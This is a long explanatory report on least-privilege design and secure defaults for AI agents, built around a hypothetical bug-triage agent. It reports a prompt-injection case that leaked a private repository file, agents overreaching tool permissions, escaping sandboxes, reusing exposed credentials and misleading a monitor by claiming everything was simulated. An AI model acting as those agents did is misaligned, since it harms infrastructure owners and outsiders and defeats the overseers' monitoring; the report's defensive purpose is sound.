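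The disagreement is mostly about read access. Oso's ranking makes sense for an agent that works on trusted documents and reports to one employee, but it is risky for an agent that publishes its output.

Parkinson and colleagues offer a way to account for both. They suggest illustrative weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, an order similar to Oso's. But they treat confidentiality separately, by forbidding certain combinations of access. Neither a single ranking of permissions by severity nor the table above can express such a rule.

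Another approach is to prioritise credential lifetime. InfoQ (2026) describes a survey by the access-management company Teleport in which 67% of organisations used static credentials for AI, and their use correlated with a 20% increase in incident rates. Ambient cloud credentials would do well by this measure because they expire, but expiry does not restrain an agent that can request new ones. Static credentials may also not be the cause of the higher incident rates. In the same survey, the organisations most confident in their AI deployments had more than twice the incident rate of the less confident ones, which the survey report does not explain. Companies that use agents more heavily might have more confidence, more static credentials and more incidents.

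### The bug-triage agent, layer by layer

The bug-triage agent needs to read issues in one repository, post comments and call its model. Suppose the company joined GitHub before 2023 and runs its CI jobs on an Amazon Kubernetes cluster whose nodes let pods reach the metadata service. The company has changed no defaults. Its one relevant choice was to let the nodes' role read and delete backups, because a backup program on the same machines needs that access.

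| Layer | Intended access | Effective access |
|---|---|---|
| CI job | Read issues and post comments | Also change code, packages and deployments, and use any secret the workflow names |
| Container | Run the triage program | Also act as root and install other software |
| Pod | None in the cluster | List the kinds of object the API offers, and connect to every other pod |
| Cloud machine | None | Change the machine's network connections, download the company's container images, and read or delete backups |
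| Network | GitHub and the model's service | Any internet address |

The cloud machine's excess access is the most urgent problem. The agent could use it to read or delete the backups, which may hold the whole customer database, without exploiting a flaw. The CI token comes next, because the agent could use it to change the company's code. Running as root adds little to either risk. An agent running as an ordinary user could still request the machine's credentials and use the CI token, and the company can delete the container after each job.

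Suppose the company fixes the token, narrows the nodes' role and blocks all outbound traffic except to GitHub and the model. The agent can now only read one repository and comment on its issues. A few months later, a developer notices that many bugs start in shared libraries and gives the agent read access to the company's other repositories so it can find the cause. The reviewer approves the change because the new permission is read-only and the agent can't write anything except comments.

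A stranger can now open an issue asking an AI agent to fetch something from a private repository and include it in its reply. The security company Noma demonstrated this in a test of GitHub Agentic Workflows, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). The workflow could read other repositories in the organisation and post comments. Noma opened an issue in a public repository, and the agent published the contents of a file from a private one. GitHub's guardrails did not prevent this. The cross-repository access in Noma's test was a configured permission, not a default.

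The agent could leak the file only because it could both read private code and comment publicly. If it could read only public code, it would have nothing secret to reveal, and if it could report only to employees, it would have no direct way to tell an outsider. The firewall does not prevent the leak because it allows the comment through.

Defaults can produce the same combination without anyone widening the agent's own permissions. In the original setup, the company had granted access to backups for another program, and the metadata service passed that access on to the triage agent. One team may have approved the backup access and another the comments, with neither seeing both. Microsoft therefore recommends tools that analyse aggregate permissions.

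Parkinson and colleagues apply Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which says that within one session an agent should not have all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a way to communicate externally or change something. The triage agent's job requires untrusted input and a public channel, so the company can remove only the access to sensitive data without changing the job. Read access to anything private is therefore among the most dangerous permissions this agent could receive, although following Oso's advice would mean dealing with it later.

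Parkinson and colleagues make the restriction last for the whole session, because private text stays in the context (the material the model is working from) even if the agent's read access is withdrawn halfway through a job. In their worked example, a deceived agent gains access to several private repositories and then asks to open a pull request on a public one. The rule blocks the request, and blocks it again after the agent has lost its access to the private repositories.

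GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes one setting that can remove the sensitive data and another that can remove the untrusted input. The first limits the agent to named repositories, and the triage agent could still do its original job within that limit. The second hides content from people below a chosen level of trust. GitHub Next's sample triage agent, for example, reads issues only from trusted contributors. This would work for an internal project, but on a public one it would exclude most of the people who report bugs.

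### Is this just the old least-privilege problem?

Sonrai Security's *How AI Agents Accumulate Permissions Over Time and the Associated Security Risks* states that agents "don't introduce a new class of problem" but make an existing one worse. This is largely right, because Saltzer and Schroeder's principle applies to agents unchanged, and every default in the ranking was a known weakness before anyone ran an agent on it.

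The harder part is working out the least privilege an agent needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents are valuable because they work flexibly, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start. It proposes limits at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what the agent asks the tool to do, how much data comes back, and what the agent can pass to a sub-agent. For example, the triage agent's comment tool should work only on the issue that started the job. Ordinary cloud roles don't take into account which step the agent is on.

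The right permissions can also change during a single task. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers a coding agent that needs a second file for one part of its work and keeps access to it afterwards. Santos-Grueiro built a monitor that withdraws such access when that part ends, and compared it with a version that made the same grants but never withdrew them. When agents tried to reuse the access after that part had ended, the monitor refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. That result follows almost directly from the design, and the test did not measure how often an agent would reuse old access unprompted. The more useful finding is that agents completed the tasks equally well whether or not their access was withdrawn.

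Excess permissions matter even if agents don't use all of them, because agents sometimes do use them and nobody can predict when. Some accounts overstate the difference between agents and human users. Oso found that workers used 4% of their application permissions over 90 days, and warns that an agent with the same permissions could reach all the available data in seconds. But Oso measured people, not agents, and labels the comparison illustrative. In the simulated tests of tool choice, 5 of the 11 models overreached in no more than 30% of scenarios.

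### Is the model's behaviour the real fault?

The same tests are good evidence that the model's behaviour matters. All the models had the same tools in each scenario, yet Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, overreached in 64.9% of cases, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Additional training aimed at privilege also substantially reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools. The UK AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access on purpose, so a permissive default cannot explain its incident.

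Many practitioners seem to agree with this objection. In the survey that Zorz describes, respondents chose their two main controls on AI. Explicitly defining what an agent may do was the least popular answer, chosen by only a quarter, while guardrails built into the AI were near the top. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio attributes this to friction. He says companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, but rarely reach that point.

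However, a deployer cannot easily check a model's behaviour in advance. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* found that general safety training did not reliably carry over to the choice of tools. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release testing did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found in the Irregular incidents. It has since tried several monitors on the records of the three main cases. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

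Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This may well be true of the worst cases, but the PocketOS agent was doing ordinary work. A model with better judgement would have stopped at the credential mismatch, and a token limited to web domains would have protected the database whatever the model did. PocketOS couldn't retrain Claude, but it could have kept the token out of the agent's files, and Railway could have offered a narrower token.

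### Will capable models find unknown flaws anyway?

OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July through a flaw that Artifactory's developer did not know about, so strict settings will not contain every agent. This is a serious reason not to rely on defaults alone, especially for developers who test their strongest models without the usual safeguards.

Even strong models use the easy route when there is one, as Claude did in the incidents Anthropic reported in July. An agent may need many attempts to find a new flaw, but it can often use an available credential with a single request.

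A security flaw gives an agent only a starting point, and how far it can go from there depends partly on the permissions it finds. At Hugging Face, a credential with narrow permissions stopped one of the agents that had broken in.

More capable models make narrow permissions more valuable, as long as the agent can't bypass them. Suppose an agent that takes over one of a company's machines could do $1 million of damage with a broad credential and $50,000 with a narrow one. If the chance of a takeover is 1% a year, narrowing the credential saves an expected $9,500 a year. If better models raise the chance to 10%, it saves $95,000. The saving would shrink if the agent could break through the next barrier as easily as the first. A company that expects to run such models should therefore also move the shared kernel, and any service its agents must use, higher in the ranking.

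## Does changing a default change what people run?

A vendor can tighten a default for all its future customers with one release. Amazon, GitHub and Google did this in four well-known cases between February 2023 and mid-2024. The results suggest that new deployments are much more likely to have the stricter setting, but old ones can keep the permissive setting for years, and templates or copied code can bring it back. New agents often run in older accounts, which may still have the permissive setting. For example, a company may install its bug-triage agent this week in a GitHub organisation it created in 2019.

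### Why permissive defaults persist

Vendors often choose defaults that make it easier for customers to use the features they want. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, issued in 2023 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from 12 other countries, points out that these defaults also leave customers exposed to attacks on features they don't need.

A stricter default can also break working systems. AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* tells customers to check that their machines do not depend on IMDSv1, the older metadata service, before making IMDSv2 the default for an account. AWS has an incentive to be cautious about tightening defaults because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, people complain about refused access but may not notice excess access.

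Many vendors also treat secure configuration as the customer's job. Some publish a hardening guide, which lists settings for customers to tighten at their own expense. CISA notes that after a breach, manufacturers sometimes say the customer failed to enable a security feature or follow the guide.

### The case for secure defaults

CISA and its partners want the vendor to carry this burden. A product that is secure by default protects against the most common threats without extra charge or work. Customers can still loosen the settings, but the product should make them "acutely aware" of the added risk. GitHub's override for fetching a stranger's code fits this description because its name includes "unsafe". Google takes much the same position. De Burgh and Kapoor (2024), in *Introducing stronger default Org Policies for our customers*, say it is moving from requiring customers to harden its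 products towards documenting how they can adapt the default security.

CISA's argument is mainly about efficiency, because a few manufacturers can each fix a setting once, while millions of customers would have to find and change it separately, often without a security specialist. The main difficulty is that a vendor doesn't know what each customer's program needs, as AWS argued when it gave new Lambda functions broad roles. CISA also accepts that secure defaults may raise development costs and that smaller manufacturers may struggle. Its argument is strongest for settings that few customers need, such as public access to stored files.

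CISA's position does not compel vendors to act, and its *Secure by Design Pledge* is voluntary and not legally binding. A company that makes no measurable progress is only encouraged to tell the agency what it tried. CISA says the number of signatories grew from 68 in May 2024 to more than 250. CyberScoop later reported that Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, two of the initiative's chief architects, were leaving the agency, though its acting director said the work would remain a priority.

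### Four changes of default

None of the four changes altered what customers already had:

| Change | Date | What gets the new default | What keeps the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 blocks public access to stored files | All regions by 27 April 2023 | Every new bucket (a container for files) | Existing buckets |
| GitHub makes job tokens read-only | 2 February 2023 | New enterprises, new organisations outside an enterprise, new repositories in personal accounts | Existing enterprises, organisations and repositories, and new ones that inherit from them |
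| Amazon moves towards requiring IMDSv2 | In steps, March 2023 to mid-2024 | Machines that use certain images, launch methods or new machine types | Existing machines, and new ones outside those steps |
| Google stops granting the Editor role automatically | 3 May 2024 | Organisations created from that date, and some from the preceding three months | Other existing organisations |

The S3 change was smaller than it sounds, because buckets were already private until someone opened them, as AWS's *Heads-Up* explains. Under the new default, Amazon rejects attempts to make a bucket public unless someone has first turned off the block on public access, so a single mistake is no longer enough to expose a bucket. Amazon also turned off access control lists, an older way of sharing files, by default. According to AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022), its web console had blocked public access to new buckets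 since 2018 and turned off their access control lists since 2021. The 2023 change extended both settings to buckets that customers create with scripts, templates and other tools.

GitHub replaced a default it called "too permissive", but a new repository inherits its setting from the organisation that owns it, and a new organisation inside an enterprise inherits its setting from the enterprise. A repository created today in an older organisation can therefore still have the permissive setting.

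Amazon moved to IMDSv2 gradually and never switched all new machines to it. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023), Amazon Linux 2023 required IMDSv2 from March 2023, and the console's quick-start launches did so from November. Machine types released from mid-2024 would use only IMDSv2 by default, but customers could turn IMDSv1 back on, even while a machine was running. On 25 March 2024, AWS added an account setting that requires IMDSv2 on all new machines in a region, but customers have to turn it on (AWS, 2024).

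Google included its change in a bundle of seven policies for new organisations, one of which stops people from creating permanent keys for service accounts. Administrators can remove any of these policies, but De Burgh and Kapoor recommend making an exception only for the projects that need it.

### Adoption over time

Datadog publishes the most useful series of figures, drawn from its own customers. *State of AWS Security* (2022) covered more than 600 organisations. *State of Cloud Security* (2024) covered thousands across three clouds and includes comparisons with 2023. The 2023 figure for IMDSv2 comes from Datadog Security Labs, the company's research group. The 2025 figures come from Tafani-Dereeper's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (2025) and a summary by Datadog Security Labs (2025).

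| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon machines that require IMDSv2 | 7% | 21% | 32% | About half |
| S3 buckets covered by a public-access block | No figure | 73% | 79% | "Plateauing" |
| Azure storage containers covered by a similar block | No figure | No figure | 42% | 58% |
| Google machines with excessive permissions | No figure | 37% | 33% | 23% |

Some of these figures are hard to compare across years. In 2024 Datadog reported that 32% of all machines required IMDSv2 and that the average organisation required it on 47% of its machines, so organisations with many machines must have lagged behind those with few. If the 2025 figure is also an average across organisations, adoption hardly changed that year. The Google figures for 2023 and 2024 count machines with risky permissions through the default service account, while the 2025 figure counts "overprivileged"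 machines, which Datadog may have defined differently.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), the November edition, reports on a newer default that matters for AI, but doesn't update any of these four measures. Microsoft's Azure Foundry automatically creates long-lived keys with each new resource, and 97% of Azure organisations leave that behaviour unchanged. Among organisations that use Amazon Bedrock, 17% use its long-lived keys. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Azure figure counts organisations that leave automatic key creation on, whether or not they use the keys. An agent that finds an unused key can still use it.

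### New machines and old ones

The best evidence that defaults affect what people run comes from comparing machines of different ages. In September 2024, 42% of the Amazon machines launched in the previous two weeks required IMDSv2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old.

But the two groups probably differ in more than age. The newer machines may belong to more careful teams, and well-run companies may replace their machines within a year, leaving neglected ones in the older group. Datadog attributes the overall increase partly to greater awareness, Amazon Linux 2023 and the new account setting. The account setting is off until a customer turns it on, so its effect reflects customers' choices. Even among the newest machines, 58% did not require IMDSv2, as one would expect when a vendor changes the default for only some launches.

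Some of the improvement would probably have happened without the changed defaults. Among organisations that connect GitHub Actions to AWS, the share that use only short-lived credentials rose from 37% in 2024 to 45% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. That is eight or nine points a year, and Datadog mentions no change of default behind it. The share of machines requiring IMDSv2 rose faster, by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and by 11 the following year. The difference is too small to credit the defaults with most of that rise, especially as Datadog's sample of customers also changed.

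The S3 figures are weaker evidence. Coverage rose by six points in the year to September 2024, and Datadog thinks Amazon's new default contributed. But the share of buckets that were public only fell from 1.5% to 1.48%. Many of those buckets may be old, or public on purpose.

Microsoft began blocking public access by default for Azure storage accounts created after November 2023. The share of public containers on Azure fell from 5% in 2023 to 2.6% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025. Datadog calls such mechanisms "extremely powerful", but the new default may not have directly caused the whole decline, because it did not apply to older accounts. For the share to fall that quickly, customers must have either created a great many new containers or closed old ones, and closing old ones is not a direct effect of the new default.

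The Google data are even weaker evidence about cause, because Datadog collected its 2024 data only four months after Google's change, and the change applied almost entirely to new organisations. It probably explains little of the fall from 37% to 33%.

A better test would compare resources that the same organisations created shortly before and after a default changed. AWS could run this test for S3 using its own records. CISA asks manufacturers to measure how well their security settings work in the field and to publish anonymised results. Such data would let outside researchers check the effect.

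### How long the old setting lasts

A new default spreads faster when customers replace the resources that carry the setting more often. Suppose all of a company's machines start with the old setting. Each year the company replaces a randomly chosen fraction *r* of them, and a fraction *q* of the replacements get the old setting from a template. After *t* years, the share of machines with the old setting is (1 − *r*)^*t* + *q*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*].

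If the company replaces 30% of its machines a year and no templates restore the old setting, about 34% of machines still have it after three years, and it eventually disappears. If templates restore it on a fifth of the replacements, about 47% still have it after three years, and the share never falls below 20%.

Companies may replace machines every few weeks, but they often keep a bucket for as long as they need the files in it. They hardly ever replace a GitHub or Google Cloud organisation, so *r* is close to zero and the old setting can last indefinitely. However, an administrator can correct an organisation-wide setting in one place. On GitHub, this would restrict the token of every job whose workflow file doesn't specify its own permissions. Amazon's account setting for IMDSv2 doesn't update existing machines, so someone has to change those separately, according to AWS's *EC2 Instance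 Stack*.

Google's policy against permanent keys applies to new organisations and seems to do little about old credentials, many of which are still active. Among Google service accounts with active keys, the share with keys more than three years old rose from about 17% in 2023 to 29% in 2026. The policy may have caused part of this rise by reducing the number of new keys, which would make old ones a larger share of the total.

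### Templates and copied code

A new machine can have a setting chosen years ago. Amazon's Auto Scaling groups replace machines automatically, and according to AWS, the replacements take their metadata settings from the group's launch template or configuration. A company that rebuilds its machines every night from an old template may therefore never get the new default.

The Fedora Project points out that machine images can have the same effect if nobody has set the IMDSv2 flag on them. SUSE's *Image Changes in AWS EC2 for IMDS Access* announced the stricter setting for images of new distributions and new service packs. A company that stays on an older service pack or builds its own images may have to set the flag itself.

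Other software can depend on the old default. Amazon was about to disable access control lists for new S3 buckets when a customer of the deployment company Octopus Deploy pointed out that the company's built-in step for uploading files to S3 required one (Octopus Deploy's *Upload to AWS S3 bucket permissions*). Until the vendor changes such a tool, customers who want to use it with new buckets have to turn access control lists back on.

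GitHub's change had a similar effect on published examples. A popular type of reusable workflow step saves a job's changes back to the repository, which requires write access. After February 2023, git-auto-commit's developers added that permission to the sample code in their instructions for one such step (*Mention new permission requirements in usage docs*). The step needs the permission, but reviewers can now question it, which is an improvement. However, someone who copies the sample into the triage agent's workflow, perhaps for an unrelated step in the same job, may give the agent write access without thinking about it.

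A strict default can also lead people to grant more access than they need. Datadog suggested in 2022 that repeated "access denied" errors lead teams to write overly broad IAM policies. If a job fails because its token is read-only, the quickest fix may be to grant every permission instead of finding the missing one. A vendor could make this less likely by naming the missing permission in the error message.

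### What warnings achieve

No controlled study seems to have compared a documented warning with a changed default. The early history of IMDSv2 is probably the closest substitute. Amazon released it in November 2019 and explained its benefits, but new machines accepted the old version unless the customer specified otherwise. In September 2022, 93% of the machines in Datadog's sample still did not require IMDSv2.

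The problem had been well publicized. Attackers had exploited the type of flaw that IMDSv2 guards against in several high-profile incidents, including the Capital One breach, and Senator Ron Wyden had written to Amazon about it. Datadog blamed IMDSv2's low adoption on the lack of a secure default.

Compatibility explains only part of the delay. In 2024, 70% of Amazon machines had used only IMDSv2 for two weeks, but just 32% required it. The owners of roughly 38% of machines could apparently have turned off the old version without breaking anything. A two-week window could miss a monthly job, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many owners had never looked at the setting.

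In 2021, GitHub gave workflow authors finer control over job tokens. GitHub (2023) reported that a significant number of workflows still had full write access by default, though they didn't need it. It released a tool that monitors a workflow and recommends the minimum permissions. The tool helps the teams that install it, but those teams are probably also the most likely to have read the documentation.

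CISA gives several reasons why hardening guides fail. Customers may not find them, the instructions can be complex enough to require programming, and many guides assume the reader understands how attackers work. Some guides are ineffective even when customers follow them exactly. CISA offers no measurements to support these claims. It recommends that vendors run field tests to see whether customers carry out the instructions correctly.

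It also suggests repeated alerts inside the product, like a car's seat belt chime. These reach administrators who would never open a guide, although too many alerts would teach people to ignore them all. Alerts would also help with old deployments, which a new default does not change.

AWS and Google both responded to Unit 42's findings about their agent platforms by changing documentation. Judging by IMDSv2's record, those changes alone probably won't alter the permissions of most existing agents.

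## What should a secure-by-default baseline for agents contain?

A baseline is a minimum set of restrictions that applies to every workload of a given type unless someone grants an exception. A vendor can build one into its product's defaults, and a company can impose one on its own systems. In 2026, governments, AI developers and makers of sandbox products published several baselines for agents. These baselines largely agree on what to restrict, but they differ widely in how much network access they allow by default.

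### Government guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's May guidance is the broadest. It recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and widening their access in phases as an organisation learns how they behave.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August, after the summer's incidents. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy a system needs, to deny network connections by default where possible, and not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the NCSC wants agents always to run in a sandbox. For especially risky work, it considers a disconnected environment with tools downloaded in advance the most robust approach.

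In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published the US guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which the US government now calls "super intelligence" agents, on long tasks with little supervision. It recommends infrastructure that is discarded after one use, a strict allowlist for network access where possible, and a monitored gateway for any traffic the agent needs. It also advises designing controls on the assumption that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". On that assumption, a company can't justify leaving a permission in place by arguing that the agent probably won't notice it.

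All of this guidance is voluntary. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the October document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes for model tests. The document is less useful for the company with the bug-triage agent, because it concentrates on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. NIST, NSA and CISA treat an action that follows a prompt injection as instructed, so the attack on Cline's triage agent would probably not count as a control incident. The company therefore has to plan for such attacks under its ordinary security procedures.

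### Anthropic's and OpenAI's new rules

In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The practices apply to cyber evaluations, not to customers using its ordinary, safeguarded models. By default, each evaluation runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only permitted connection is to the model's API, and the tester keeps the API keys outside the sandbox. The tester must verify this configuration before every evaluation, because a check at the start of a contract would not reveal a connection opened later.

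Before a series of runs, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading its configuration and then by trying to escape. People closely supervise this test, which runs without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. The tester also confirms that the task is solvable. During each run, a monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model goes out of scope.

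Anthropic says prompts should word limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". That kind of description was false in Irregular's tests, but the instruction would still have been valid.

OpenAI's plan for its research systems assumes that an agent may take control of any single workload, service or machine. It requires high-risk code to run in virtual-machine sandboxes, with separate network restrictions at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. Technical controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary.

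If two layers of protection failed independently, each in one attempt in 100, both would fail in only one in 10,000. But they protect much less if both allow traffic to the same vulnerable service, such as Artifactory. OpenAI is therefore also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that its sandboxes can still reach.

OpenAI now allows high-risk workloads to reach the internet only through a cache of web content. This connection deserves attention because in May agents used OpenAI's WebCache to send write requests to Hugging Face with other people's exposed credentials, and one set up a proxy there. OpenAI says it allows other workloads to fetch live pages through the cache case by case, which suggests that high-risk ones are not allowed to. That restriction would close the route, provided the cache also does not pass on anything the agent writes.

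Strict isolation took Anthropic a lot of work. It set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default as part of a wider security effort that began in April. During that effort, it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. A company with one triage agent has far less to change and can buy much of the isolation ready-made.

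### Defaults in sandbox products

Agent Sandbox is a Kubernetes project for running agents. Kubernetes (2026) introduced it in March as a standard way to run a single, long-lived container that keeps its state. According to the project's overview, Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, it leaves isolation to other software, such as gVisor or Kata Containers, which runs pods in small virtual machines. The simplest example in the overview specifies neither, so a team that copies it gets the cluster's default, which may be a plain container on the shared kernel.

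The network default is stricter than for an ordinary pod. Kubernetes' release notes, *Announcing Agent Sandbox v0.2.1!*, say that a sandbox template without its own network policy now blocks internal cluster addresses, the company's private cloud network and the metadata server. Previously, such a template could leave the sandbox with unrestricted network access, as vicentefb (2026) explains in *feat*, the proposal for this change. The new default would keep the triage agent away from its node's cloud credentials, but it leaves the public internet open, so the agent could still send a secret to any outside address. The default is also applied through templates, so a sandbox that a team creates directly, as in the simplest example, probably does not get it.

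An administrator can add a much stricter policy that the project publishes separately. Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* rejects any sandbox that lacks gVisor or resource limits, receives a service-account token, runs as root or keeps any Linux capability. The policy requires scheduling settings specific to Google's Kubernetes service, so people using other services have to edit it. Its documentation says that keeping a pod off the node's own network effectively blocks the metadata server, but on Amazon's cloud a pod with a separate network can still reach that server if the hop limit is 2.

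Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI often run on a developer's laptop. Without a sandbox, the operating system generally lets an agent use any file or login that the developer's account can use, so the agent's own permission settings are the main restriction. Docker sells a sandbox that runs the agent in a small virtual machine. The sandbox has much stricter defaults than an ordinary Docker container, and it blocks the agent's outbound connections unless a rule allows the destination.

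The starting list is fairly generous. Collabnix's *Network policy*, a community workshop, shows that the default rules allow common tools, including package registries and code hosts. The file settings are also permissive. If the developer does not choose a folder, the sandbox gets the current one, and the agent can change or delete anything in it, including build scripts and Git hooks, which are small programs that Git runs automatically. If the developer later runs an altered script on the laptop, it runs outside the sandbox. Docker offers a safer mode that makes the original repository read-only and gives the agent a private copy.

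kagent, the framework whose official installation had no login, also offers sandboxed agents. According to kagent's *Agent Sandbox*, they build on the Kubernetes project but start with no outbound access and can write only to their working directory and a temporary folder. Two hosting companies, Vercel and Cloudflare, chose opposite network defaults for the sandboxes they sell:

| Sandbox or rule | Network access at the start |
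|---|---|
| Vercel Sandbox | The whole internet |
| Kubernetes Agent Sandbox, with a template | The public internet, but no internal addresses or metadata server |
| Docker's sandbox for agents | Destinations on a list, which initially includes common development services |
| kagent's sandboxed agents | None until the team lists domains |
| Cloudflare's containers | None, except requests that the customer's own code handles |
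| Anthropic's rules for cyber evaluations | The model's API only |

### A baseline for the triage agent

The table below combines these sources into a baseline and applies it to an agent that reads issues and posts comments. Other agents would need different permissions, but somebody should decide what to do about every row.

| Item | What the triage agent gets | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Own identity | An identity that no other program uses | Cloud and cluster administrators |
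| No ambient credentials | No Kubernetes token, no access to the metadata service, no passwords in its environment | The team that runs the cluster |
| Egress by allowlist | GitHub and the model's service | A gateway outside the agent's machine |
| Short-lived, narrow tokens | Permission to read issues and comment on one of them until the job ends | The service that issues the token, with a second job that checks each comment |
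| Stronger isolation | gVisor or a virtual machine if it runs code | A cluster policy that rejects anything weaker |
| Limits on destructive actions | No permission to delete or edit other people's work | The system that holds the data |
| Logs | A record of its actions and connections that it cannot change | The security team |
| Access test | A check that everything outside its task fails | Someone outside the team that built it |

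Instructions in the prompt help, but they can't replace any of these controls. The Australian Signals Directorate and the October US guidance both recommend stating clearly what an agent may not do. In preliminary tests, a setup that included better instructions made OpenAI's models attack infrastructure far less often.

Even a low rate of attacks can produce incidents over many runs. Suppose an agent would attack something out of scope in 20% of runs on a broken task, and better instructions reduce this to 0.2%. Over 1,000 such runs, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. This estimate assumes that nobody is trying to make the agent misbehave, but strangers can keep rewording a prompt injection in a bug report until it works.

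### Identity and credentials

Other systems identify an agent only by its credential. If the triage agent shared a token with the release job, GitHub could not refuse a request from one and accept the same request from the other, and the logs would not show which one made a change. Telling the agent to sign its comments would not help, because any program with the token could write the same signature.

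The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys. It also recommends keeping a register of approved agents and regularly comparing it with the agents actually running. Any agent or key missing from the register should get no access. This takes some administrative work, but it lets the organisation find identities that remain after their agents are gone, a common problem with machine identities.

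The standards for agent identity are unfinished. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of comments to NIST, lists companies such as Okta and Twilio that want verifiable identities for agents. The commenters agreed that NIST's existing identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for this purpose. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how current standards could apply to agents. A company can create a separate service account and cloud role for each agent without waiting for the result.

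Removing ambient credentials is probably the easiest item for the triage agent, because it needs neither the cluster's API nor the node's cloud role. It does need credentials for GitHub and its model, but these can stay outside the sandbox. In Docker's product, the agent sends a request without the key, and a proxy on the host adds the key before forwarding the request, so the agent can use the key without seeing it. Anthropic also requires testers to keep model keys outside the sandbox, as does the evaluation platform METR describes in its documentation.

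A proxy of this kind prevents theft of the credential, but a deceived agent can still make any request that the proxy will authenticate, so the credential also needs narrow permissions. According to Mascellino, the NCSC's list of what to count covers API keys, permissions granted through login services, keys for remote machines, and sessions that are already logged in. On a laptop, those sessions could include every site open in the developer's browser, if the agent can control that browser.

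The Australian Signals Directorate recommends issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them, and checking authorisation at every request. If a system checks only at start-up, an attacker can exploit permissions that are no longer appropriate. In the directorate's example, a support agent with cached permissions keeps using account-management functions after an attacker compromises one of the agent's components.

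A short-lived token can expire halfway through a long task and cause an error, and agents that encounter errors are more likely to try something more powerful. The system should therefore renew the token automatically while the task remains approved, and revoke it when the task ends. A narrow scope restrains a running agent more than a short lifetime does. GitHub's job token can be limited to issues but covers every issue in the repository, so the company's second job needs to reject comments on any issue except the one that started the run.

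### Network access

The gateway that enforces an allowlist has to run somewhere the agent cannot modify it. A firewall rule inside the container is weak if the agent runs as root, and an instruction in the prompt is even weaker.

Blocking the internet will break some tasks. *Updating egress policies on running sandboxes*, from the sandbox vendor Tensorlake, explains that agents' work often has two phases. During setup, the sandbox usually needs open internet access to fetch code and packages. Once the agent starts its work, the sandbox may need far fewer connections. Tensorlake lets a team tighten the network rules between the two phases without restarting the sandbox.

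Cloudflare warns that a package installed over an open connection could send a token to any server, so the company running the agent should finish setup before it puts a credential or a private file in the sandbox. A malicious package might survive into the second phase, but it could then contact only the approved destinations. Cloudflare points out that each approved destination is also a way to send data out.

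A fixed list of allowed sites does not suit every agent. Blaxel's *How to add outbound allow-listing and egress control to an agent sandbox* gives the example of a research agent that has to fetch arbitrary pages. One solution is a separate service that fetches pages for the agent and sends the website nothing but the address. The address can still carry stolen data, so such an agent should have no access to private files. Blaxel also notes that a newer form of encryption can hide a website's name from the filter. A strict gateway would have to refuse connections whose destination it cannot identify, which will occasionally block a legitimate site.

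Blocking everything by default is right for the triage agent, because it needs only two destinations and both are known in advance. Docker's approach is a reasonable compromise for coding agents, whose work often depends on public packages, as long as the developer removes destinations the project doesn't use. Vercel's open default is harder to justify. A customer might accept it for a sandbox that holds nothing valuable, but an agent with an open connection can also harm outsiders. The companies that Claude attacked during Anthropic's tests had no say in what access it received.

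### Isolation for code the agent runs

A triage agent that can only read issues and propose comments runs no code of its own, so an ordinary container that meets Kubernetes' restricted standard is probably enough. If the agent has a command line, or installs packages to reproduce a bug, it needs a stronger boundary between the code it runs and the machine. Instructions to the model can't provide this boundary, because code that attacks the kernel might come from a package the agent installed for a legitimate reason.

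OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code, and Anthropic moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to more robust isolation. Neither company says it does this for all workloads, presumably because stronger isolation uses more memory and slows execution. The level of isolation should depend on what the agent can run, which a cluster policy can check, rather than on how well the team expects the agent to behave.

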